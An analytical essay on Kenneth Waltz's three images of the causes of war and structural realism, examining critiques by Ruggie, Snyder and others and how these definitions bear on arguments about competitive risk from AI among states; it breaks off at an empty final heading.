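# Waltz's third image and the idea of structural risk from AI

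## The three images of the causes of war

The three images are a scheme for sorting explanations of war by whether they place the main cause in human beings, in the internal makeup of states, or in a world of states with no government above them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the scheme in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) and argued that the third kind of cause keeps war possible whatever people and governments are like. Some writers make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, holding that competition would make it dangerous even if every developer were careful. Like Waltz, they place the source of the danger in the situation the actors share rather than in the actors' character, so objections to his argument also bear on theirs.

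Waltz (1924–2013) began the book as a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. In the preface to the 2001 edition, he recalls reading widely for an oral examination and finding that authors on the same subject reached contradictory conclusions. He sorted them by where they located the major causes of war. He could also use these categories to test plans for peace, since every plan assumes a cause of war. For example, new constitutions will do little good if human wickedness causes war, and the moral conversion of individuals will do little if the cause is the absence of a world government.

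### Human nature

In the first image, wars come from selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. Augustine traced them to original sin, which had damaged both reason and will. Spinoza, writing in the seventeenth century, thought that fully rational people would cooperate out of self-interest, and that people fight because passion overrules reason. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, pointed to an inborn desire for power. He also named a second cause of conflict, competition for scarce goods with nobody to arbitrate. Waltz took up this second cause because conflict of that kind can arise even when nobody is evil.

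The proposed remedies depend on how optimistic the writer is. Optimists want to educate people, improve their morals, or give their energies another outlet. The philosopher William James, for example, proposed drafting young people to mine coal, man ships and build roads. Pessimists such as Augustine and Morgenthau expect no cure and look to government and the balance of power to limit the damage.

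Waltz's main objection to the first image is that human nature, which does not change, cannot explain why there is war in some years and peace in others. It may have caused the war of 1914, but then it also caused the peace of 1910. He compares the first-image answer to a runner's explanation that he lost because he ran too slowly, which is true but does not help his trainer. Waltz does accept one point from the pessimists, their warning against expecting too much of reason in politics.

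### The internal makeup of states

Second-image explanations find the causes of war inside the state. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin advised rulers that the best protection against civil war was a foreign enemy, and in 1861 the American secretary of state, William Seward, gave Lincoln similar advice. Waltz spends most of his effort on the hopeful version of the idea, that reforming states brings peace.

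Liberals thought the people had an interest in peace, while their rulers had an interest in war because it gave them an excuse for taxes and tighter control. Thomas Paine concluded that popular sovereignty across Europe would remove the cause of war. Immanuel Kant wanted those who would have to fight to decide whether to go to war, and hoped that republics would come to obey a common law without anyone to enforce it. Textbooks therefore place Kant in the second image, as Waltz did in 1959. This placement is disputed, including by Waltz himself. *Kenneth Waltz's Kantian moral philosophy* (Prichard, 2024) shows that Waltz argued against this reading in a 1962 article and later called himself a Kantian.

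Liberals agreed on the diagnosis but disagreed about what to do. Richard Cobden, the nineteenth-century English free-trader, relied on commerce and good example and opposed any interference abroad, while Giuseppe Mazzini and Woodrow Wilson were prepared to fight for a democratic world. Waltz thought Cobden's approach left peaceful states at the mercy of states that did not follow their example. He also thought Mazzini and Wilson's approach could justify endless war, since any means looks acceptable if democracy is the only peaceful form of government.

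Socialists blamed war on capitalism, as liberals had blamed it on despotism. Marx expected states to disappear along with capitalism, so he never had to say which of the two caused war. His successors expected socialist states to live side by side, so they did have to say, and events went against them. The Second International, the federation of socialist parties, repeatedly passed resolutions against war, but on 4 August 1914 its largest member, the German party, voted unanimously to fund the war. A generation later Tito's Yugoslavia broke with Stalin's Soviet Union, though both were communist.

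Waltz accepts that, in an important sense, bad states lead to war, but he denies that this means good states would bring peace. Even if capitalist or despotic states start wars, it does not follow that socialist or democratic states would keep the peace with each other, unless the internal makeup of states is the only cause of war.

### Anarchy and the stag hunt

In the third image, the cause of war is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025), a study of the origins of Waltz's later theory, finds that scholars of all schools agree on roughly this definition. Anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos, since states under it trade, sign treaties and often live peacefully for decades.

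Waltz took the argument from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, along with a story that illustrates it. Five hungry men who can barely speak to one another happen to meet. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each of them, so they agree to trap one together. Then a hare comes within reach of one man. The hare would satisfy him too, so he grabs it, and the stag escapes.

The stag hunt can fail even if none of the five hunters is greedy or foolish. Waltz grants that the man who leaves to chase a hare is moved by hunger, and that reason favours a habit of cooperation in the long run. But the man could also reason that if he let the hare go, the next man might chase it and leave him with nothing. Waltz gives no numbers here, but a little doubt about the others can be enough to justify leaving. Suppose each of the other four is 95 per cent likely to stay at his post, independently of the rest, and one deserter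 is enough to lose the stag. The chance that all four stay is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If the hare is a certain meal, staying is the better choice only if a share of the stag, together with the value of the habit of cooperation, is worth at least 1.23 times as much as the hare.

For states, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are many sovereign states, and no authority above them can enforce rules.
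2. Each state therefore judges its own grievances and ambitions, and their judgments will sometimes conflict.
3. Any state may use force when it values what it hopes to gain more than it values peace.
4. Because any state may do so at any time, all must stand ready to meet force with force, or pay the price of weakness.
5. The right policy for each state thus depends on the policies of the others, which it does not control.

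From these Waltz concludes that war is a standing possibility among states, whatever their character.

The argument against the liberals and socialists rests mainly on the second premise. Rousseau held that even a well-governed republic, whose policy serves all its citizens, has only a particular will in relation to the rest of the world. Its people may sincerely believe that their aims are fair to everyone while their neighbours disagree, so a good state can start an unjust war. The fourth and fifth premises explain why a state that wants peace may attack first. If it waits, the other side may gain the advantage.

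At the end of his chapter on Rousseau, Waltz says that the absence of "automatic harmony" under anarchy does not by itself make war inevitable. That conclusion also requires that some states be willing to use force to get their way, and he thought history gave ample evidence that some are.

Waltz allows that states could in principle be good enough to make enforcement unnecessary, and he examines what that would take. In the stag hunt, every man would have to define his interest in the same way, choose the same method, agree at once on how to handle any surprise, and rely completely on the other four. Rousseau made a similar point about an imagined society of true Christians, in which a single hypocrite would get the better of all the rest. Waltz wrote in 2001 that reliable peace among states under anarchy would require "the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them." The perfection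 must be uniform because one bad state spoils the arrangement, and enduring because the others have to prepare today for the prospect that a good state will turn bad.

Those preparations create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950. In his later essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz describes the usual sequence. A state arms to defend itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure of its purpose, so they arm in response, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. Alliances grow in the same way. Cobden had pointed out in 1849 that no country would be safer if all of them doubled their forces, or in more danger if all of them halved them. Waltz answers that recognising this is not enough, because no state can count on the others to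 make the cut.

The security dilemma depends on more than anarchy, however. Clarkson lists four conditions on which realists generally agree: anarchy, the ability to do harm, the wish to survive, and uncertainty about others' intentions. Following Rousseau, he adds that the actors must also be able to worry about the future. Anarchy alone is therefore not enough to show that actors must compete, because a change in one of the other conditions could ease the competition while anarchy remains. For example, states would fear one another less if they could verify one another's intentions, or if their weapons were useful only for defence.

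The third image implies that the remedy for war is a government over states. Rousseau wanted a federation with a legislature, an army able to compel every member, and no right to leave. Waltz calls the logic of world government unassailable but considers it unattainable in practice. He also fears that people might die trying to unite, or succeed and live under something worse than war. He therefore accepts the third image's explanation of war without adopting its remedy. He advises governments that no policy is peaceful in itself, because disarming may calm a rival in one case and tempt it in another.

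Scholars still disagree about whether Rousseau meant all this. Karman argues in *International Anarchy Revisited* that Waltz misread Rousseau and that a constant state of war between states does not fit his philosophy. Clarkson defends Waltz's reading, arguing that Rousseau attributed conflict to circumstances such as geography and how close together people live, rather than to human nature. The five premises do not depend on Rousseau's authority, so the dispute is more about where the argument came from than whether it is sound.

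### Permissive and immediate causes

Waltz treats anarchy as a permissive cause of war, a condition that lets war happen, and he explains the idea with bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, but more people who want the money would do it if banks were easier to rob. A robber's need for money, boldness and contempt for law explain a particular robbery, and Waltz calls these the immediate, or efficient, cause. Weak policing is the permissive cause, and it explains why robberies become common.

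Anarchy is the permissive cause of war. Summing up Rousseau, Waltz writes that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them." The immediate causes belong to the first and second images. Waltz concedes that the state system does not make state A attack state B. Whether A attacks depends on location, size, power, interests, type of government and past history, so explaining a particular war requires studying these factors. The third image describes the framework, but only the first two identify the forces at work within it.

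In preventive war the two kinds of cause are hard to separate. State A may attack State B because it fears what B will be able to do in ten years. The immediate cause is A's fear, but A is afraid because nothing will restrain B then. Anarchy comes nearest to producing a war by itself in this case, which is also the closest to a race, where each side moves early because it fears the other's future strength.

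The distinction matters in practice because when an effect has several causes, removing one may not remove the effect and may make matters worse. Waltz's example is the 1930s, when the Western democracies became more inclined to peace and Hitler became more belligerent. Improvement in some of the actors helped peace only if the others improved too.

### Can a constant explain a variable?

Waltz dismissed the first image because human nature did not change between 1910 and 1914, and so cannot explain why peace gave way to war. Anarchy did not change in those years either, so the third image seems to fail by the same standard. Jack Donnelly, a critic of the whole approach, goes further and argues, as Prichard reports it, that anarchy is only a context for action and explains nothing.

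Waltz replies that his theory explains why war recurs, not why particular wars break out. War has kept coming back over thousands of years, among tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and even street gangs, although the quarrels behind the wars have little in common. He reasons that some of the explanation must therefore lie in what the cases share.

A defender of the first image could say the same of human nature, which all those groups also share. A better reason to prefer anarchy as the explanation is a comparison that Waltz's robbery example suggests. Inside a well-run state, people with the same human nature settle most disputes without killing one another, because courts and police enforce the settlements. Without that enforcement, violence rises. Anarchy is constant among states but not inside them, so its effect can be observed by comparing the two. The comparison is imperfect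 because countries with governments still have civil wars, and Waltz admits that a feeble world government would have them too, so a government's effectiveness evidently matters more than its existence.

Waltz's second reply is that although anarchy stays the same, the number of great powers changes, and he expects the frequency of war to change with it. His formal definition of structure had included the distribution of power since 1979. This gives the theory something that varies, but it does not explain the timing of the original example, the war of 1914, because the great powers were the same in 1910. Explaining that timing still requires looking at the alliances, the leaders and the July crisis. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses anarchy to explain a particular war, but it leaves largely intact the claim that anarchy explains why war recurs.

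### The democratic peace

The most serious challenge from the second image to the third is that political scientists have found few if any clear cases of war between two established democracies, although democracies have fought many wars. No world government prevented these wars, so if anarchy affected all states alike, pairs of democracies should have fought about as often as other pairs in similar circumstances. The obvious explanation for the difference is the kind of state they are.

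Part of the democratic peace thesis fits Waltz's scheme. A permissive cause leads to war only when there is also an immediate cause, and democracies may simply give each other fewer reasons to fight. The idea that they can rely on this and stop preparing for war with one another does not fit. In a 2000 essay, which Prichard quotes, Waltz wrote, "If the democratic peace thesis is right, structural realist theory is wrong."

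Waltz answers briefly in the 2001 preface that the democratic peace is "a thesis, or a purported fact, but not a theory", meaning that a pattern in the historical record still needs an explanation. He then uses the third image to argue against it, saying that under anarchy, states of any kind could reliably remain at peace only if all of them were perfect and stayed so. He also remarks that peace is "the noblest cause of war", repeating his old warning about crusades.

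In his 2000 essay, Waltz examines the evidence for the democratic peace and asks who decides which states count as democracies. Before 1914, some American scholars regarded imperial Germany as a model of a modern democratic state, with wide suffrage, honest elections, competing parties and a free press. After August 1914, its enemies decided it was not the right kind of democracy. The political scientist John Owen proposed that the peace holds between democracies that see each other as liberal. In Waltz's view this "rather gives the game away", since a state can change its opinion of a rival when a quarrel begins. Waltz also cites Christopher Layne's finding that some democracies came close to war with each other and drew back because they feared a third party, not because they were particularly reluctant to fight a fellow democracy.

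These replies weaken the thesis but do not refute it. The complaint about definitions applies to scholars who reclassify a country after it has gone to war, and much less to those who fix their criteria beforehand. Layne's cases show that fear sometimes kept the peace, but fear in a few near-wars cannot explain the whole pattern. The demand for perfection is the weakest reply, because the democracies in the record were far from perfect and still kept the peace with each other. The evidence for the thesis is also limited, because war between any two given states is rare and democracies were few until well into the twentieth century. Many of them then spent the Cold War allied against the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to stay at peace unrelated to their constitutions.

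Waltz's argument is stronger when it relies on the word "enduring". A government that trusts a fellow democracy assumes that it will still be one in twenty years, and that assumption can prove wrong, as it did for those who trusted the Germany of the 1920s. How much a state should arm against such a change depends on how likely it thinks the change is, which anarchy alone does not determine.

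## What counts as structure in Waltz's theory

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz traced the recurrence of war to the system of states, but he did not define that system precisely enough to show what would change it. He defined it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding work of structural realism, or neorealism. In that book, structure means the arrangement of states, which Waltz reduces to two features, anarchy and the distribution of power. He places nearly everything else, including most effects of technology, at the unit level, which covers states and their dealings with one another.

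In *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, his introduction to a 1986 volume of essays on Waltz, Keohane explains that if Waltz's account of structure is adequate, anyone who wants to change world politics has to work within the limits that anarchy sets. If Waltz has left out too much, he writes, economic interdependence, international institutions and the information available to governments deserve more attention.

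### Reductionist and systemic theories

Waltz calls a theory reductionist when it explains a whole by the properties of its parts. The first and second images are both reductionist because they trace war to the character of people or of states. A systemic theory also considers how the parts stand in relation to one another, since the same actor may behave differently, or get different results, in a different position. In chapter 4 of the 1979 book, Waltz distinguishes "He is a troublemaker", which describes a man's character, from "he makes trouble", which describes what happens. The first does not imply the second, because the people around a troublemaker may be strong enough to stop him, just as a peacemaker may fail to make peace.

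Waltz gave a historical example in his reply to the critics in Keohane's volume. The English historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1976 that for years after the Second World War he had expected another German bid for supremacy in Europe. When none came, he concluded that the Germans had changed their national character. Waltz thought Taylor had mistaken a change of position for a change of character, since Germany was no longer a great power. The example does not settle which explanation is right, because the victors had also occupied and divided Germany and overseen the writing of new constitutions, so its internal makeup changed along with its rank.

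Many earlier scholars used the word "system" but still explained events by adding up the policies of individual states. Waltz complained that in their theories the system was "all product" and had no effects of its own. But he wanted the study of the system to add to the study of states, not replace it. In the preface to the later edition of his first book, he recalls that he replaced the term "levels of analysis" with "images" because readers who think in levels tend to pick whichever one suits their subject. He thought a systemic approach should help them understand all three levels together.

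### The three-part definition

Waltz defines the structure of any political system, domestic or international, by three things:

1. The ordering principle, which is hierarchy inside a state, where some have authority over others, and anarchy among states.
2. The functions of the units, meaning whether different parts of the system do different jobs.
3. The distribution of capabilities, meaning how much power each unit has compared with the others.

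Waltz omits the functions of the units from his definition of structure in international politics. Inside a state, courts, legislatures and armies do different jobs and rely on one another. Among states, nobody can enforce such an arrangement, so a country that relies on another for its food or defence takes a risk. Each state therefore tries to do the whole range of tasks itself. Norway and India differ enormously in what they can afford, but both make laws, collect taxes, run police forces and maintain armies. If all states perform the same functions, differences of function cannot explain why one international system works differently from another. That leaves anarchy and the distribution of capabilities as the two parts of the definition. Waltz thinks this definition marks off international politics as a subject that can have its own theory.

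Waltz includes the distribution of capabilities in structure, even though power is an attribute of individual states. He argues that the distribution belongs to the system, because an observer can see it only by comparing all the states. The same could be true of ideology, since the share of democracies in the world is also a distribution. Waltz replied in 1986 that in a system where states must look after themselves, their behaviour varies more with their power than with their ideology or form of government. This is an empirical claim that does not follow from his definition of structure, and the record of peace between democracies counts against it.

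On this definition, structure can change in only two ways. The distribution of capabilities can shift, above all when the number of great powers changes, or anarchy can give way to hierarchy. Waltz reserves the word "transformation" for the end of anarchy. The Second World War changed the structure by leaving two great powers in place of several, but states still had no authority above them, so he regarded the system as the same one.

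### What the theory explains and what it leaves out

Waltz mainly wants to explain balancing, in which states try to offset a stronger rival's power by arming or forming alliances. He expects it wherever the order is anarchic and the units in it want to survive. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of the 1979 book, Ruggie (1983) points out that Waltz predicts that states will try to offset a rival's power, not that they will end up equal. Whether they do depends also on what they know, how burdensome alliances are, and what the states themselves are like.

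Waltz also wants to explain why very different states behave alike. He finds similar conduct among the warring states of ancient China, the Indian kingdoms that the ancient writer Kautilya advised, the Greek and Italian city-states, and the states of modern Europe. He gives two twentieth-century examples as well. President Roosevelt expected the wartime alliance against Germany to last, but Waltz says realists would have predicted its collapse after victory. He also says that almost any Chinese government able to fight would have done so in 1950, when a great power's forces approached its border through Korea. Waltz made both claims after the event, so they support the theory less than forecasts would have.

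Waltz did not think his theory could explain foreign policy. When the political scientist Colin Elman proposed using it that way, Waltz (1996) answered in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* that "my old horse cannot run the course." His theory explains why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. A theory of foreign policy would have to explain why states in similar positions behave differently, so it would have to cover what happens inside them. Economists likewise keep a theory of firms separate from their theory of markets. Outside pressure alone can explain a state's behaviour only when it outweighs everything inside the state, which Waltz says "seldom happens."

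Waltz does not claim to predict when something will happen. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, France had good reason to seek an alliance with Russia. In 1879 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, made a lasting alliance with Austria-Hungary, and balance-of-power theory implied that other powers would form one against it. France and Russia did not complete their alliance until 1894, four years after Bismarck had left office. Waltz credits the delay to Bismarck's skill and concludes that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. This is a sensible reading of the history, but it makes the theory hard to test, because Waltz sets no limit on how long a state can resist structural pressure before the delay counts as evidence against him.

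Jackson argues in *Analyticism* that critics have misjudged what Waltz's theory is for. In his view, most of the debate since 1979 has consisted of attempts to add leaders' perceptions or domestic politics to a deliberately spare definition of structure, so that it would yield testable predictions about particular states. If the theory was never meant to make such predictions, it cannot show by itself that the United States or China must adopt a particular policy on AI.

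### Nuclear weapons as a unit-level change

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Waltz's definition, and he discussed them repeatedly. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he distinguishes changes of the system from changes in it. He counts big changes in transport, communications and the means of fighting as changes in the system, at the unit level, and calls the introduction of nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest such change in history. Nuclear weapons changed how some states provide for their own security, and possibly for that of others, but states still had to provide it for themselves because the weapons did not put any authority above them.

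In his 1986 reply, Waltz noted that great powers had fought more wars than minor states over the centuries, and he attributed this to their position. After 1945, war between great powers became much harder to start, and poor and weak states did more and more of the fighting. Waltz concluded that a unit-level change had "much diminished a structural effect." He also admitted that he could not say whether nuclear weapons or having only two great powers had done more to keep the peace.

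An essay published by E-International Relations accepts Waltz's view of what nuclear weapons do but argues that it undermines his theory. If a unit-level weapon makes war very unlikely whatever the other material conditions are, then structure does not have the primacy that the theory gives it. Waltz answered objections of this kind by saying that importance does not determine what counts as structure. If structure included everything important, there would be no need to study the units. This answer keeps his definition consistent but weakens his reason for preferring a spare one. He says we can learn a small number of big and important things from structure, and whether great powers will fight each other is surely one of the biggest.

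Technology enters Waltz's structure in one way, by changing the distribution of capabilities among states. He ranks states by their population, territory, resources, economic strength, military strength, political stability and competence, and an invention can raise a state's economic or military strength. The American atomic bomb of 1945 changed the distribution because only one state had it, and the Soviet test of 1949 changed it again. The bomb also changed how fast and how badly states could hurt one another, which remained true after both had it, but Waltz places that change at the unit level.

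### Ruggie's critique

John Gerard Ruggie accepted much of the theory and wanted to repair it. His main evidence was the shift from medieval to modern Europe, which he considered the most important change in international politics in a thousand years. Medieval Europe was an anarchy by Waltz's own account, since neither pope nor emperor exercised central rule. Yet its politics differed from modern Europe's in ways that no shift of power among rulers can explain.

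Medieval and modern politics differed in how people divided authority. A medieval ruler often held land from another ruler, who might in turn be his vassal somewhere else, and several people could have rights over the same territory. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, who imagined a king of France sending three letters on the same day: one to the count of Flanders, his unruly vassal; one to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who drew a regular pension from the French king; and one to the king of Sicily, a sovereign ruler who also belonged to the French royal house. It makes little sense to ask which of these letters concerned foreign policy. Modern sovereignty replaced such arrangements with territories where only one government has authority, much as modern private property gives an owner the right to keep everyone else out.

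Ruggie concludes that Waltz dropped the middle part of his definition, differentiation, because he misread it as meaning that units do different jobs. Ruggie takes it to mean the principle that separates one unit from another. On Ruggie's reading, medieval and modern Europe had different structures although both were anarchic, and a future system could differ in structure from the modern one without a world government.

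Ruggie's other complaint is that Waltz cannot explain where structural change comes from. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, whom Waltz followed on other points, thought that societies change as their "dynamic density" increases, meaning the amount, speed and variety of dealings among their members. Ruggie lists population growth, new technologies, changes in industry and shortages of resources as pressures of this kind. Waltz tended to dismiss them as long as the United States and the Soviet Union still ranked above all other states. Ruggie thought he should have asked whether they made it harder for two great powers to manage the effects of anarchy. He uses Waltz's own phrase to criticize him, saying that Waltz treats what happens at the unit level as "all product", or only an effect of structure, although structural change can have no other source.

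Waltz answered that Ruggie's rule would include everything in structure. If property rights belong to structure because they affect how states deal with one another, so do nuclear weapons and national ideologies. A definition with so many elements would also stop applying to ancient China or India, and would make every notable change seem to create a new system. Waltz agreed that many unit-level changes alter what happens between states, and said he too would be surprised if the pressures on Ruggie's list did not. He also agreed that any change of the system must begin in its parts, but denied that this makes the parts' activities belong to the structure.

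This reply works well for dynamic density, since the cause of a structural change need not itself be structural. It works less well for medieval Europe. Waltz praises Ruggie's history of the medieval state but says we learn nothing from it about the structure of international politics, which leaves him unable to describe the difference between a Europe of overlapping lordships and a Europe of sovereign states. Ruggie's amendment is also narrower than Waltz suggests, because it adds only the question of how the units divide authority and does not require anyone to add weapons or ideologies.

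### Between structure and the unit level

Other scholars largely kept Waltz's definition of structure but objected to putting everything else at the unit level. In *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little proposed a category called interaction capacity, which they regard as systemic but not structural. It covers the transport, communications and organisation that determine how far and how fast people, goods, armies and information can move through a system. Interaction capacity matters because anarchy creates pressure only among states that can reach one another. Imperial Rome and Han China, for example, lived under anarchy because no authority stood above them, but neither could send an army to the other, so they had no reason to arm against each other.

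Glenn Snyder made a similar suggestion in a 1996 article on neorealist theory. He used the term "structural modifiers" for system-wide conditions that change the effects of both anarchy and the distribution of power but are less fundamental than either. His examples include military technology, norms and institutions. On this view, nuclear weapons changed how dangerous the system was for great powers without changing its structure.

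Waltz did not accept additions of this kind. In his answer to Elman, he says that a theory is not a collection of variables, and that anyone who adds one must show how it fits into a coherent explanation. His 2000 essay still places transport and communications at the unit level. The demand for coherence is fair, and Snyder's category is loose enough to include a great deal. But "unit level" is a poor description of nuclear deterrence. When two states can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack, their shared vulnerability depends on what both of them have, so it is not an attribute of either and can be seen only by comparing them. Waltz uses the same reasoning to count the distribution of capabilities as structural. Shared vulnerability is better described as a condition of the system, separate from its structure, and this description still allows Waltz to say that anarchy has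 not changed.

### Applying the definitions to AI

None of these writers was discussing AI, but their definitions give different answers depending on what an AI system does.

Suppose one government uses AI to analyse intelligence or manage its supplies. All of the definitions place this at the unit level because it is an improvement in one state. It would affect structure only if it raised that state's economic or military strength enough to alter the distribution of capabilities, as a better steel industry might have done in the nineteenth century. If many countries adopted the same system and dealt with one another much faster as a result, Buzan, Jones and Little would see a change in interaction capacity, and Ruggie would see a rise in dynamic density.

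If AI makes attack easier relative to defence, for example by finding flaws in software faster than defenders can repair them, it shifts what scholars call the offense-defense balance. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes one common measure of this balance, the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. If that amount falls from three dollars per dollar of defence to one, attack costs a third as much. Some theorists define the balance by technology alone and call technology its only systemic variable, because geography differs from place to place. Blagden treats the balance as an intervening variable. In his account, states compete for other reasons, and the balance affects whether one of them believes it can gain by attacking.

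Blagden's account fits Snyder's idea of a modifier, but Blagden argues that the effect of technology depends on geography. The same weapon may help an attacker on an open plain and do little for one who must cross a sea, so a change in technology need not affect all states equally. Waltz would treat such a change as he treated nuclear weapons, as a unit-level change with wide effects.

Finally, an AI system might let one state dominate all the others. Waltz says that anarchy would end if all states pooled their sovereignty or if some conquered the rest, so he would have to count this as a transformation. The change could come in stages. A state with a large lead might first become the only great power, as the United States did when the Soviet Union collapsed, which would change the distribution of capabilities but leave anarchy in place. Anarchy would end only when the leading state could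 make rules for the others and enforce them. Even then, the AI system would be the cause of the new structure rather than part of it.

Ruggie's definition also covers an outcome that Waltz's does not describe well. The dominant state might control weapons and computing everywhere but leave other governments in charge of schools, courts and taxes. Authority over the same territory would then overlap, somewhat as it did in medieval Europe.

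| Does it change structure? | Waltz | Ruggie | Buzan, Jones and Little | Snyder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state uses AI as a tool | Only if it shifts the distribution of power | Only if it shifts the distribution of power | Only if it shifts the distribution of power | Only if it shifts the distribution of power |
| AI makes attack easier | No, a unit-level change | No, but a possible source of later structural change | No, but systemic if it changes how states can reach one another | No, but a structural modifier |
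| AI lets one state rule the others | Yes, anarchy ends | Yes, and the division of authority may change too | Yes, anarchy ends | Yes, anarchy ends |

If officials believe that the first country to build a certain AI system could dominate the others, they have a reason to hurry, whether or not such a system is possible. Anarchy is part of that reason, because no higher authority would protect the losers. But anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why governments would race for this technology rather than another. That depends on what the technology can do and what officials believe about it, and Waltz's definition of structure excludes both.

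## How anarchy is supposed to shape behavior: socialization and selection

Waltz held that governments act, not structures, but a government's position among other states makes some actions more rewarding than others. In chapter 4 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he describes two processes through which this position influences behavior. In socialization, actors come to behave alike through imitation, praise and pressure. In competitive selection, actors who behave less successfully lose ground or disappear. Both processes make actors more alike without anyone planning it. If competition can make a careful government or company careless, it has to do so through one of these processes.

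### Socialization

Waltz starts with George and Martha, the married couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* Each provokes the other, and their quarrel takes a course that neither controls. In a larger group, members praise those who follow its customs and mock or avoid those who do not. The group becomes more uniform because some give in to this pressure in order to stay and others leave because they cannot bear it.

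Waltz's example among states, in chapter 6, is Soviet Russia. When Leon Trotsky took charge of foreign affairs in 1917, he expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the office. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending an international conference at Genoa, and they signed a treaty with Germany at nearby Rapallo. Waltz concludes that even a government that despised the customs of diplomacy had to adopt them to get what it needed. But the Soviet government kept aims that other states did not share, and it was also running the Communist International, which organised revolutionaries in other countries.

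Waltz thinks imitation is strongest in military affairs, where falling behind is most dangerous. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan copied the Prussian general staff. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz says this only shows that they were outside the immediate arena of competition. The explanation is plausible but too convenient, because he could explain any state's failure to copy in the same way. Testing it requires a measure of the danger each state faced that doesn't depend on whether the state copied.

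The political scientist João Resende-Santos attempted such a test in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), which compares Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Chile had just taken territory from Peru and Bolivia and was in dispute with Argentina when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 to rebuild its army. Argentina, facing a stronger Chile, brought in German instructors around 1900 and introduced conscription. Brazil was in less danger and moved later, hiring a French mission in 1919, after Germany had lost the First World War. Resende-Santos finds that governments copied sooner and more extensively when they faced a greater outside threat, and that they copied whichever army had recently proved itself in war.

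Three countries is a small sample, but they faced different degrees of danger in the same region and period, which makes them a fairer test than Waltz's examples. Danger does not explain everything they copied, however. Chilean soldiers also adopted Prussian helmets and the Prussian parade step, which gave no advantage in battle, so some of the imitation was probably about prestige.

### The market analogy

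Waltz borrowed his account of selection from economics. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces it to Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, who were answering a problem in the theory of the firm. By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had good evidence that managers did not calculate the most profitable course and often lacked the information to do so. The three economists argued that markets could behave as if managers did:

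1. Firms do things differently, whether by design, by habit or by chance.
2. Some of these ways of doing business earn more than others.
3. Firms that earn more grow, and firms that lose money shrink or close.
4. The profitable methods therefore spread through the market, and they spread faster if other firms copy them.

Enke compared the surviving firms to houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night. The flies' survival doesn't show superior analysis, since equally clever flies are dying outside.

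Waltz replaced firms with states and profit with survival. States that look after their own security do well, others "fall by the wayside", and successful policies come to prevail. Rendall points out that this freed realism from assuming that governments are rational and that people lust for power, two assumptions that critics were attacking. Waltz said that rationality in his theory "means only that some do better than others", whether through skill or luck.

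Waltz knew that the analogy between states and firms was imperfect. In chapter 5 he notes that firms compete within limits set by governments, including antitrust laws, food standards and laws against shooting a competitor. States face no such limits, so their competition can take deadlier forms. But he observes that states die far less often than firms. He would bet on the United States, France and perhaps even Uganda over Ford, IBM and Shell to still exist in a hundred years.

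### How often states fail

Competitive selection needs failures, or at least large losses, to remove the less successful policies. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that about a third of some 200 states had disappeared since 1816, most of them through violence, but that violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were most at risk.

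Fazal's finding about buffer states is awkward for Waltz because a government can copy another state's policy but not its location. Rendall makes a similar point with a question from the legal scholar John Setear. Germany overran Belgium and Norway in 1940 but not Switzerland and Sweden, and Setear asked whether Swiss and Swedish foreign policy had really been so much better. Rendall adds that state deaths came in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long quiet periods between them. During those periods, a state could survive a lot of bad policy.

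An example with invented numbers shows how much the rate of failure matters. Suppose that half of a hundred firms and half of ten great powers follow a poor policy. Each year, a firm with the poor policy has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a firm with the good policy has a 5 per cent chance. For great powers the chances are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. In both groups the poor policy doubles the risk. Newcomers replace those that fail and adopt the two policies in the proportions found among the survivors. The expected share still following the poor policy then falls as follows:

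| Years | Firms with the poor policy | Great powers with the poor policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 47% |
| 40 | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | under 1% | 38% |

Selection would need more than four centuries to change the mix of great powers as much as it changes the mix of firms in forty years. Luck also matters more among great powers. Seven or eight firms fail in the first year, so the results should be close to the average. A great power fails only about once in thirteen years, and at first there is a one-in-three chance that the one that fails was following the good policy.

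Imitation changes the result. If each year 5 per cent of the great powers that still had the poor policy dropped it after observing their rivals, the share with that policy would fall from 50 to about 18 per cent in twenty years, even if none of them failed. Among states, socialization therefore has to produce most of the change that selection produces in a market. Because governments can misjudge whom to copy, this reliance on socialization makes the outcome depend more on what they believe.

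Selection is often weak among firms too. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that nothing ensures that more firms are founded than can survive, so competition need not be fierce enough to leave only the best adapted. Rendall cites firms owned and run by their workers. Many have lasted for decades alongside conventional rivals, even though they put other goals, such as keeping jobs, ahead of maximising profit. The economist Gregory Dow suggests that they compensate by being more productive. A competitor can therefore survive while keeping some principles that put it at a disadvantage, if it has an advantage elsewhere.

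### What selection favours

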